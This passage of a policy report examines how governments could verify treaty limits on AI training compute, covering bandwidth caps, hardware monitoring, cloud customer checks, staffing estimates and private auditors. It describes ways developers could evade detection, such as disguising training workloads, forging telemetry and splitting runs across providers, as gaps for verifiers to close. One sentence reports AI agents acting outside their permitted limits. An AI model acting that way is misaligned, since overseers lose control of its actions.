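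Few authorities own that many chips, and developers will be reluctant to send their models, code and data to an authority that does. The authority could instead supervise while the work is repeated on the developer's own machines, after checking that the machines had not been set up to return false results. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the method was one to five years from being usable by rival states, which would also need a facility they both trusted.

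Recomputation confirms only what the developer declared. The auditor still has to account for the remaining chip-hours, since a developer could document one run perfectly and leave out another.

### Making large runs impractical

An operator that only serves models could avoid much of this scrutiny by showing that its chips cannot work together on a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups.

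Limiting how much data each group of chips can send can block training without blocking text services, because training requires far more communication. In the usual training method, every group would have to share its proposed changes to the model after each step. For a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 800 gigabytes. With 800,000 steps in 90 days, a step takes about 10 seconds, so each group would have to send roughly 80 gigabytes a second. A group writing 100,000 tokens a second for users sends about 0.4 megabytes a second, or 200,000 times less. The limit would need to be set between these two rates.

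Inspectors could enforce the limit with network equipment, cameras and visits, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that this system could be ready in under a year. But a limit suited to text might block services that produce images or video, and developers are finding ways to train with less communication. The authority would have to lower the limit as those methods improved.

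Other proposals would build the monitoring into the hardware. FlexHEG, one such design, would put a secure processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof box. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the processor could record how much computation the chip had done and which data it had used. Scher and Thiergart estimate that FlexHEG is two to five years away. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a cluster. These would help an authority check a declaration of the work done, but the authority would still have to decide whether that work was allowed.

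### Asking the people who did the work

Interviewing employees requires no new technology. A large training run involves many employees, including the engineers who restart it when chips fail. Investigators could ask several of them separately how many chips the largest job used, when it began and which model it produced, then compare their answers with the logs. Employees will know whether a three-month run took place, though probably not its exact FLOP total.

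Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, and five of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include whistleblower protections. Without them, an employee who reports a hidden run may lose their job or be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

A host state has a harder time checking a training run because the people who know most about it may be abroad. At the hypothetical site in Johor, Malaysian officials could question the technicians who replace failed machines, but the engineers who designed the run would be in Shenzhen. To question them, Malaysia would need China's help or a permit condition requiring the operator's customers to make staff available.

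### Why one compute threshold is not enough

The rule of six operations per parameter per token describes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection. Developers now do much more after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users and takes about two operations per parameter per token.

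Take a model with 100 billion parameters:

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 |
| Writing attempts | 20 trillion | 4 × 10^24 |
| Training on selected attempts | 5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The total is above 10^25. If a treaty counted only the computation that changes the model, the total would be 9 × 10^24 and the run would be allowed. An official reading the scheduler log might also mistake the second stage for ordinary serving, and so might a power detector trained to accept text generation.

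Synthetic data, which is training material generated by another AI model, creates a similar gap. Most of the computation may have gone into the model that generated the data, perhaps at another company in another country. A smaller model can learn a great deal from this data while its own training stays far below the threshold. The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem in a recital, an explanatory passage without binding force, which counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward the training total. An authority applying it would have to trace where the data came from.

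Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the training total. Scher and Thiergart expect much of the danger to come from later training and from the use of existing models. A treaty that kept a compute threshold would at least have to specify which stages count and require developers to report the computation they use after pre-training. It would also need some direct test of what the models can do.

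### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has broader legal powers over developers of general-purpose models than any other authority outside the developers' home states. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

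The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One set, whose recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) links the requests to incidents in which AI agents acted outside their permitted limits.

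Mondaq mentions no request for compute records. The AI Act requires providers to document the computing resources and time they used for training, so the Commission can obtain the developer's own total. It is much less able to check that total, because the data center is usually in the United States and the Act gives the Commission no right to inspect it. The Commission can demand any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which might include scheduler logs or cloud bills, but these would come from the company under investigation. A host government with the inspection powers described earlier, by contrast, could obtain the chip-hours but might have no legal right to the developer's account of the model.

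If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. The rules, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, allow it to request access to the model through the developer's online interface, or to the source code, and to appoint independent experts. The Commission is also building secure test environments, according to etailment. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers.

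### Testing a model is a different task

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have more experience testing advanced models than most governments. Both have relied on voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, under their earlier names, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The tests covered potentially dangerous skills, including biology and cyberattacks.

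Such tests help a government decide whether a model is dangerous, but they are poor evidence of whether its developer kept to a limit on training. A model can perform badly after a very large run, and a small model can do well because it learned from a larger one. Testing also usually starts once a model exists, when a forbidden run may already be over. An unexpectedly strong result could still give an authority a reason to examine the developer's chip-hours.

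Testers also need to know that they have the right model. A developer could submit a weaker version and keep the stronger one. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the tested model has the same code and parameters as the one being trained or used. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file, would make the comparison easy, but only if the authority could calculate it on the developer's systems as well as on the test copy.

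Governments can test some models without the developer's help. In 2025 the American center evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download the models' parameters, so the center was able to run some of them on its own servers. It could measure how well the models wrote code and how easily they followed malicious instructions. But it would have needed records from DeepSeek or the data center to find out how many chips DeepSeek had used to train them.

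## Staffing and funding the national authority

A government would need staff to find data centers, track chips and check training runs, including people who can understand a developer's training logs. Most of these jobs resemble ones that governments already fill.

| Job | Work | Where a government may already have such people | What they would have to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center engineer | Compares power and cooling with declared chips; looks for undeclared sites | Energy regulator, grid company | How AI servers differ from ordinary ones |
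| Customs analyst | Matches imports and exports with the chip register | Customs service, export-control office | Chip models, modules and serial numbers |
| Inspector | Samples chips, applies seals, checks cameras | Nuclear or radiation-safety regulator, telecom regulator | How to identify a chip in a running server |
| Machine-learning engineer | Compares logs with the developer's account of a run | Seldom anywhere in government | How to investigate a system someone else built |
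| Security specialist | Checks chip signatures; protects the authority's files | Cybersecurity agency | How AI clusters are connected |
| Lawyer | Drafts permits and orders and defends them in court | Telecom, energy or competition regulator | The treaty, and foreign limits on disclosure |

Nuclear inspectors would need the least retraining to count chips, because they already take samples, apply seals and investigate missing material. Security would be a relatively small job but an important one, because the authority's files would list where every chip in the country is and who rents it.

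Machine-learning engineers are the hardest staff to find, but a government can do some of the monitoring without them. Weather services and university computing centers run large clusters with the same kind of scheduler that commercial data centers use. Someone who has managed such a cluster can tell when 10,000 chips have been working on a single job, though it may take a machine-learning specialist to judge the developer's explanation.

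### How big the nearest bodies are

No existing body does all of this work. The closest ones test models, supervise developers or control exports:

| Body | Size | Nearest task |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 staff (July 2026) | Supervising developers of general-purpose models |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 staff (August 2025); about £66 million a year | Testing models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million a year | Testing models |
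| US Bureau of Industry and Security | Roughly 500 staff and $191 million a year (2025) | Licensing chip exports and checking foreign buyers |
| Malaysia's National AI Office | 10 million ringgit, about $2.3 million (2025) | Coordinating AI policy |
| Brazil's data protection agency | 200 new specialist posts (September 2025) | Investigating companies' use of personal data |

The EU figure comes from a Commission official, who counted 34 people in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission told the European Parliament in a reply that most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

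The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and wanted 35 more by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By July 2026 it had gained at most 20. The Commission has since proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Eight think tanks want 160 people working on enforcement by 2030, up from 36, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

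Senior posts also stayed empty. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The Commission then appointed a longtime official with experience in telecom policy and a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

The British institute grew much faster, and about 90 of its staff were technical. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The British and American annual budgets in the table come from *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint.

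These bodies would still have to learn most of a treaty authority's work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as compute use. The American export bureau knows more about chips, but it has few staff in the countries that receive them. In early 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

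The two middle-income bodies are even less ready to do this work. Malaysia's office coordinates policy and has no inspectors. Brazil's agency investigates companies, and a bill the Brazilian Senate passed in December 2024 would have it coordinate AI regulation. But Brazil recruits permanent officials through public examinations, so a new post can stay empty for a long time.

### What the skills cost

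Recent vacancies at the EU's AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn $1 million or more, which is more than eight times the top of the office's range. EU officials pay little tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap, but a large one remains.

Pay only partly explains the slow hiring. Commission staff must be EU citizens, and the Commission faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The British institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025. A small state with strict citizenship rules would have an even smaller pool of candidates than the EU.

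A treaty authority needs only a few of the kind of people who earn $1 million, to judge whether a developer's explanation of its chip-hours is plausible. For most of its other posts, it competes with nearby data centers for electrical and network engineers. It may be able to keep these engineers by paying somewhat above the civil service scale, though it should expect to lose some every year.

### How many people would 50 sites need?

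Consider a profile B state with 50 large sites, run mainly by foreign firms. Assume that:

- inspectors visit each site twice a year, in teams of four
- a visit takes three days on site, plus three days for each inspector to prepare and write up the results
- an analyst spends two days a month on each site's declarations, customs entries, logs and power readings
- each person has 180 working days a year for this work, after leave, training and meetings.

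The inspections take:

50 sites × 2 visits × 4 people × 6 days = 2,400 person-days

Dividing by 180 gives 13.3, which rounds up to 14 inspectors. The desk analysis takes 50 × 12 × 2 = 1,200 person-days, or 7 analysts. Other posts depend less on the number of sites. A reasonable minimum is three people to search for undeclared sites, four machine-learning engineers, three security specialists, three lawyers, and six people for management, administration and treaty reports. These 19 posts bring the total staff to 40.

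The number of visits makes the biggest difference:

| Visits to each site a year | Inspectors | Total posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 33 |
| 2 | 14 | 40 |
| 4 | 27 | 53 |
| 12 | 80 | 106 |

Increasing visits from two to four a year would add a third to the authority's staff. Monthly visits would require more than two and a half times as many staff as two visits a year, which is a reason to use seals, cameras and remote location checks between visits.

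In a three-day visit, a team of four has about 72 hours for checking chips if each person spends six hours a day on it. Finding a loss of 100 chips among 10,000 takes 295 checks, or about 25 hours, so three days is ample. If the treaty requires inspectors to find a loss of 16 chips, they would need 1,700 checks, or about 142 hours. The team would then have to stay six days, and with two visits a year the authority would need 20 inspectors instead of 14.

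The estimate includes only filled posts. If a fifth of posts are usually vacant, the government has to create 50 to have 40 people at work.

### Paying for it

If each post costs an average of $60,000 a year for pay, pensions and office costs, 40 posts cost $2.4 million a year, about what Malaysia gave its AI office for 2025. The $60,000 average is another assumption, and it will be too low for some countries. If the four machine-learning engineers cost $300,000 each, the total would be about $3.4 million, before travel and equipment.

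Repeating parts of a training run would cost extra. For the 400-billion-parameter run in the earlier example, renting 128 H100s for 51 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $313,000.

The government could recover the $3.4 million with an annual license fee of about $67,000 per site. A site that rents out 10,000 chips at that rental price earns the fee in less than four hours. Parliament should set the fee in law so that the authority's income does not depend on good relations with operators. Profile A states have no large sites to charge, but they need far fewer staff.

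Funding therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than the rules on how the authority can spend it. A finance ministry may readily approve $3.4 million but still refuse to let the authority pay an engineer more than a minister.

### A new agency or a unit in an existing one

The draft treaty's 120 days leave little time to create an agency. The EU's AI Act gave member states a year, until August 2, 2025, to name market surveillance authorities, which supervise AI products, and notifying authorities, which oversee the bodies that certify them.

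By June 17, 2026, only 9 of the 27 members had named both, according to a tracker at artificialintelligenceact.eu, so at most nine met the deadline. Another 12 had named one or had announced or proposed something, and 6 had named none. In November, 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), relaying a Politico report, still listed six countries without an authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. Ten more had made only preliminary decisions.

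Much of the delay came from ordinary lawmaking. Germany had to pass a statute and consult its federal states, and the law blog Technology's Legal Edge describes a draft dated September 11, 2025, more than a month after the deadline. Just before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that many governments had not announced their choice or had not yet put it into law. Several planned to divide market surveillance among multiple bodies, which means consulting more ministries. ECO News' *Government misses deadline to appoint artificial intelligence regulator* (2025) reported that weeks after the deadline, Portugal had not named a regulator and the Commission had postponed its own list of authorities.

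The European Commission can take a late government to court, but the EU changed the law before any court ruled on the delays. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because national authorities were not ready. If the parties to a treaty were equally late, they might have to postpone its first inspections.

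According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), Germany eventually chose its Federal Network Agency as the central authority and made the financial regulator responsible for AI in regulated financial services. The network agency already regulates electricity and telecoms, so it has engineers, lawyers and experience with large companies. If a similar agency monitored compute under a treaty, it would also have the grid records. But Germany still had to wait for a statute, even though it chose an existing agency.

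A host government short of time could set up a unit in its energy or telecom regulator by ministerial order, borrow customs and nuclear staff, and start with the powers those agencies already have. Parliament could add the missing powers later. However, the regulator might treat the unit as a minor department and impose its own pay scale. The EU AI Office also began inside an existing body, the Commission's digital department. Euronews (2024) reported that the plan was to transfer 20 people and recruit 80, with no additional money in the EU's long-term budget.

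A new agency can have its own pay scale and a director whom other ministries cannot overrule, but it first needs a law, offices and administrative staff. The British institute is a compromise because it sits inside a government department, but its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. For a small state, exemption from government hiring and pay rules probably matters more than formal independence.

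The monitoring unit should not be part of the ministry that works to attract data centers. In Malaysia, the same ministry handles trade and investment, so the officials who would penalize an operator work for the minister who wants that operator's next project.

### Permanent staff and secondees

Secondees, who work for the authority while another employer keeps their job open, can start sooner than permanent recruits. Borrowing an analyst from the customs service raises few problems, though the service may want the analyst back at busy times.

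Engineers seconded from companies know how the equipment works and how an operator might hide chips. But one from a cloud company would see its competitors' customers, chip counts and expansion plans, and would have good reason not to embarrass a future employer. The authority could bar secondees from cases involving their employer, its customers or its competitors, but where three or four companies run most of the large sites, that would leave them almost nothing to inspect.

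Staff on loan from operators are more useful for writing inspection manuals and building practice racks, and they should have no access to live files. The authority should pay them itself during the loan. Permanent staff can have the same conflict of interest if they hope to join an operator later, so the government should impose a waiting period on them too, and pay them enough to accept it.

### Authorities with nobody trained

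A government can meet a deadline by naming an office that cannot do the work. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, says that member states complied with the duty to name their authorities, which seems to conflict with the tracker's count. This total is large partly because the AI Act generally relies on the bodies that already supervise products such as toys, lifts and medical devices to oversee the AI in them, so a lift inspectorate can become an AI authority without hiring anyone.

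The same could happen under a compute treaty if it required each party to report only the name and address of its national authority. It would be more useful for parties to report how many inspectors the authority currently employs, how many of them have identified chips in a running server, and who would read a training log if the authority received one now.

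## Using cloud providers to keep records and report customers

A government with few engineers could require cloud companies to do some of the monitoring. The companies already know who rents their chips and for how long, because they need this information to bill customers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving companies that provide computing power a formal role between governments and AI developers. A provider would record how many chips each customer used, verify who its customers were and what they said they were doing, and cut off those who broke the rules. It would also help protect developers' models from theft. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse to let certain people board.

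Suppose the law requires notice of every training run above 10^25 FLOP. A customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days and declares that it will train several small models. If the provider then saw all 10,000 chips exchanging data for weeks, it would ask the customer to explain, and would report the answer to the authority if it was unconvincing. The law could also make the provider confirm the customer's notice before granting access, a variant the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes.

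### Checking the customer

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had already worked out the identity check in more detail. Their know-your-customer (KYC) scheme copies the checks that banks make. A customer approaching a compute threshold would have to provide proof of incorporation, name its directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and state the purpose of the work. The provider would check the answers against official registries and look into anyone the customer sublet the chips to. It would also report customers who showed warning signs on a government list, such as unclear funding.

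The threshold is a total number of FLOP, which a provider can estimate from chip-hours without opening the customer's files. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, a customer with 10,000 H100s running at the speed assumed earlier would reach those levels on days 15 and 24. The estimate will often exceed the compute used in any single run, because developers also use their chips for experiments. Egan and Heim think a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the final run.

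### The American proposal and what followed it

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making such checks compulsory. Under the proposal, from the department's export-control bureau, BIS, American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programs. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the department could also restrict certain foreign customers' access, and providers would have to report foreigners they knew to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the reporting requirement could cover every sufficiently large model, since the proposal left the Commerce Secretary to set the technical limits.

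Under the rule, the US government would have learned a good deal about foreign developers but nothing about American ones. The rule was also broader than the scheme Heim and colleagues had in mind, because providers would have had to identify every foreign customer, including one renting a single server.

The department does not seem to have issued a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an archived copy of the text collected in March 2025, lists the rule as proposed. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order on which the duty to report AI training was based.

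Export controls have since become the main source of customer checks. In May 2025 the bureau warned that supplying advanced chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese-headquartered firms was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The November 2026 rule now makes chip suppliers keep records of the checks that foreign data centers run on their customers. Both measures concern customers linked to China and other embargoed countries, and neither requires a provider to tell any government that a French or American customer has started a large training run.

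### What a provider can see

A host government that wanted to impose its own reporting duty would have to fit it to the type of service. In a managed cloud, the provider runs the software that divides the servers among customers. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole servers and installs all the software itself. A colocation company supplies little more than space, power and cooling. Heim and colleagues do not treat colocation separately, so the last column of the table below is an inference from what colocation companies normally supply. The table assumes that nobody reads the customer's code or data.

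| Information | Managed cloud | Bare-metal rental | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's legal identity | Yes | Yes | The tenant's, but not that of the tenant's customers |
| Payment | Itemized bills and the payer's account | Itemized bills and the payer's account | Rent and electricity payments |
| Chips reserved | Type and number | Type and number | No, unless the lease requires a list |
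| Duration | Start and end of each rental, sometimes to the second | Start and end of the rental | Length of the lease |
| Power | Each server, sometimes each chip | Usually each server | Each rack or cage, if it has its own meter |
| Network pattern | Traffic between servers and with the outside | Much the same, because the provider still controls the network | At most, total traffic on a connection the landlord supplies |
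| Activity inside each chip | Often | Difficult | No |
| Purpose | The customer's statement, plus clues from the rows above | The customer's statement, plus fewer clues | The tenant's statement, if the lease asks for one |
| Model being trained or served | No | No | No |
| True beneficiary | Only if the ownership documents are honest | Only if the ownership documents are honest | Rarely, since the tenant may be a cloud company with its own customers |

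Customers can hardly alter a provider's billing records, though they can fake a name or an address. Providers already have much of the technical information too. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often collect data on chip and network activity to improve their services.

The duty to report should fall on the company that has the chips, not on its landlord, as with the register of data centers. At the hypothetical site in Johor, that company is the Singaporean operator. The law would also have to override the confidentiality promises that most Malaysian operators have made to their customers.

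### How accurately the signals reveal training

The simplest sign that a customer is training a large model is the size of the order, since running a model for users seldom takes 10,000 linked chips. Software can look for finer patterns, but the evidence that this works comes from controlled tests.

Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier that identified which of ten model designs an AI job used with 95 percent accuracy, using records from more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Distinguishing training from serving is a different task. Heim and colleagues also warn that real customers' work would be more varied than the jobs studied in this field, which researchers mostly ran themselves on a few kinds of hardware.

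Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is closer to what a provider would need. Their software uses once-a-second readings from Nvidia's chips, such as power and memory use. They tested it on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, 40 serving workloads, and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the software identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but only 43 to 87 percent against the hardest disguises.

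A provider could collect these readings in a managed cloud. On bare metal the customer controls the software that reports them, and according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, whoever controls that software could forge the readings or replay old ones. In the paper's tests on one chip, four ways of disguising training slowed it by between 28 and 69 percent. A developer using them would therefore need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same amount of training, and the extra hours would appear on the bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that training and serving will become harder to tell apart as they converge, so providers may not keep this advantage.

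When reportable training is rare, even a small error rate can make most reports false. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers with sizable clusters, 10 of whom are doing reportable training, and its software misclassifies 5 percent of both these customers and the rest. It would correctly flag 9 or 10 customers and wrongly flag about 50, so about five out of six reports would be false. Heim and colleagues think a 5 percent error rate may be too high for this reason. They would have providers collect a declaration from each large customer and follow up doubtful cases.

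### A host state that relies on foreign providers

Using cloud providers would appeal to a profile B state mainly because it would need fewer staff. Suppose the 50 sites in the earlier staffing example have 2,000 business customers between them, and checking one customer's ownership takes one person-day a year. If the authority did all the checks itself, it would need 2,000 person-days a year, or 12 more people. If the providers did the checks and the authority repeated 5 percent of them, it would need 100 person-days, a little over half of one post.

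Both proposals were designed for the United States, though, where the largest providers have their headquarters. A foreign provider operating in Malaysia may report to its home government first, and that government's laws may limit what the provider can tell anyone else. To ease the privacy disputes this reporting could cause, Heim and colleagues suggest that American providers could report customers from allied countries to those customers' own governments. If an American-run site in Johor had a Japanese customer, the report would go to the Japanese government instead of the American one. The Malaysian government would not receive the report in either case unless Malaysian law required a copy.

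Malaysia could place that duty on the provider's local subsidiary and have a named director sign each report. The permit condition that customer records stay inside the country also helps here, because without it the subsidiary could reply, perhaps truthfully, that an affiliate in Dublin signed the contract and has all the records.

A local signature is weaker evidence when the provider is also the developer. Google trains models in its own data centers, and Heim and colleagues point to the financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. Both companies in such a partnership gain from fast progress, so they have a reason to agree on a false report. The paper recommends whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and perhaps antitrust limits on the closest partnerships.

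A host state can do little about a partnership between two American companies, but it can treat the provider's report as if the developer had written it and inspect the sites involved first. Relying on providers to report therefore saves the most work at sites whose customers have no connection to the provider, and these may not be the sites with the largest training runs.

### Customers who split their work

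Even an honest provider sees only its own share of a customer's computing. A developer could rent 10,000 H100s from one company for 20 days, then copy the half-trained model to another company's data center and continue training there for 20 more. Each provider would count about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the whole run would total 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting would be hard in practice. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer trying to stay below a threshold set just above today's models would need more than ten providers. This difficulty helps somewhat if the aim is to notice the next generation, but much less with a treaty limit, which a developer would break with a run 1.4 times the permitted size. Their advice to record the rate of computing as well as the total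 is more useful in that case. Both providers in the example would then have to report a customer with 10,000 chips, even though neither saw a run above the threshold.

Someone still has to combine the two reports. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information with one another, but noted that US antitrust law might restrict this. Reporting to a national authority would avoid the problem, because the authority could merge the reports without showing any company a competitor's customer list. Every provider would have to identify customers the same way, for example by the registration numbers of the customer and its ultimate parent company. The merged file would still miss any computing power the developer rented in another country.

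Officials could test the file by comparing every large customer's reported chip-hours with the chip register and the site's electricity meter, since there should be few such customers. Random checks would be more useful among smaller customers, where officials could look for several companies with the same directors, address or source of payment.

### The experience of banks

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day and any transaction that looks suspicious. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also became more evasive, and some split large deposits into smaller ones, which Congress later made a crime. A compute law could forbid such splitting from the start.

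A reporting requirement would also need larger fines. Renting out 10,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour brings in about $43 million, so a $500,000 fine for a false report would cost the provider little more than 1 percent of the contract. A fine set as a multiple of the contract's value would be harder to ignore.

Delegation also moves much of the cost to companies without removing it. According to Egan and Heim, the US agency that receives the banks' reports had a budget of $229 million in 2024. They also cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion preventing financial crime in 2022, about 178 times the agency's 2024 budget.

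Some of that money pays for useless reports. A bank risks a fine if it misses a suspicious transaction but rarely faces consequences for reporting an innocent one, so it tends to report when in doubt, and investigators have to sort through the reports. Cloud providers would have the same incentive, and a small authority could spend most of its time on their false alarms.

The authority can avoid much of this by relying mainly on automatic reports on customers that rent more than a set number of chips. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so these reports would cover few companies and require little judgment from the provider. Reports of suspicion could be limited to a short list of events, such as when a customer refuses to name its owners, or when a cluster rented to serve users suddenly starts exchanging data across all its chips. The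 authority should also tell providers which reports proved useful, so they can learn what to leave out.

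## Using private auditors

A cloud provider's report on its customers is the company's own account, so someone still has to check it. A government with few inspectors could require operators and developers to undergo outside audits, as most countries require for the accounts of large companies. An auditor would examine a site or a set of records and sign a certificate, which the authority would read instead of visiting every site.

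| What the auditor certifies | What the auditor does | How a second auditor could test the result |
|---|---|---|
| A site's chip count | Reads serial numbers from a random sample of servers and compares them with the register | Reads them again |
| A developer's compute records | Compares job logs and electricity readings with the developer's account of its training runs | Repeats the calculation, though mostly from records the developer supplied |
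| A developer's safety procedures | Reads documents, interviews staff and judges whether the company followed its own plan | Makes a separate judgment, which may honestly differ |

The value of any of these certificates depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, who pays and who can end the contract. In most audit markets, the audited company does all three. An auditor who reports 1,500 missing chips may therefore lose that client and others who hear about it, while one who finds nothing will probably be rehired next year.

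### Changing who hires the auditor

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could bar auditors who cheated. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would have cost around $800 to do properly at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

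Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random, assigned each of these an auditor by lot, and paid the auditor about $900 from a central fund. Independent engineers then made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

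The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect a check. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors had reported 73 percent of plants just under the limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it), but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

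False reports of compliance were about 80 percent less common under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors. But the new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39 percent of dust and soot readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 percent for the engineers.

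Actual pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average emissions at plants under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (Standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction came from plants far above the limits, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator punished large violations more severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

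Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they had no randomly chosen comparison group that went without it. They also warn that the results could weaken over time if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

### Hiring foreign firms to inspect imports

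Gujarat's regulator was willing to punish polluters but lacked reliable information. Other governments have hired private inspectors because they did not trust their own officials. By 2000, 50 developing countries had at some point paid companies such as SGS of Geneva to inspect imports before they left the country of origin. The inspectors checked the quantity, value and tariff class of each shipment, often sealed the container, and sent their findings to the importing government. Customs officers still collected the duty, but their superiors could compare the amount collected with the amount owed.

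*Integrity for Hire* (Yang 2008) examined duty collection in 104 developing countries between 1980 and 2000, including 19 with data from before and after they started inspections. Import duty revenue rose by 15 to 30 percent in the first five years, while other tax revenue barely changed. The extra duty came to 2.6 times what the inspections cost. Governments chose when to start, so this evidence is weaker than a randomized trial, but the result held within periods when the national leader, finance minister and head of customs all stayed the same.

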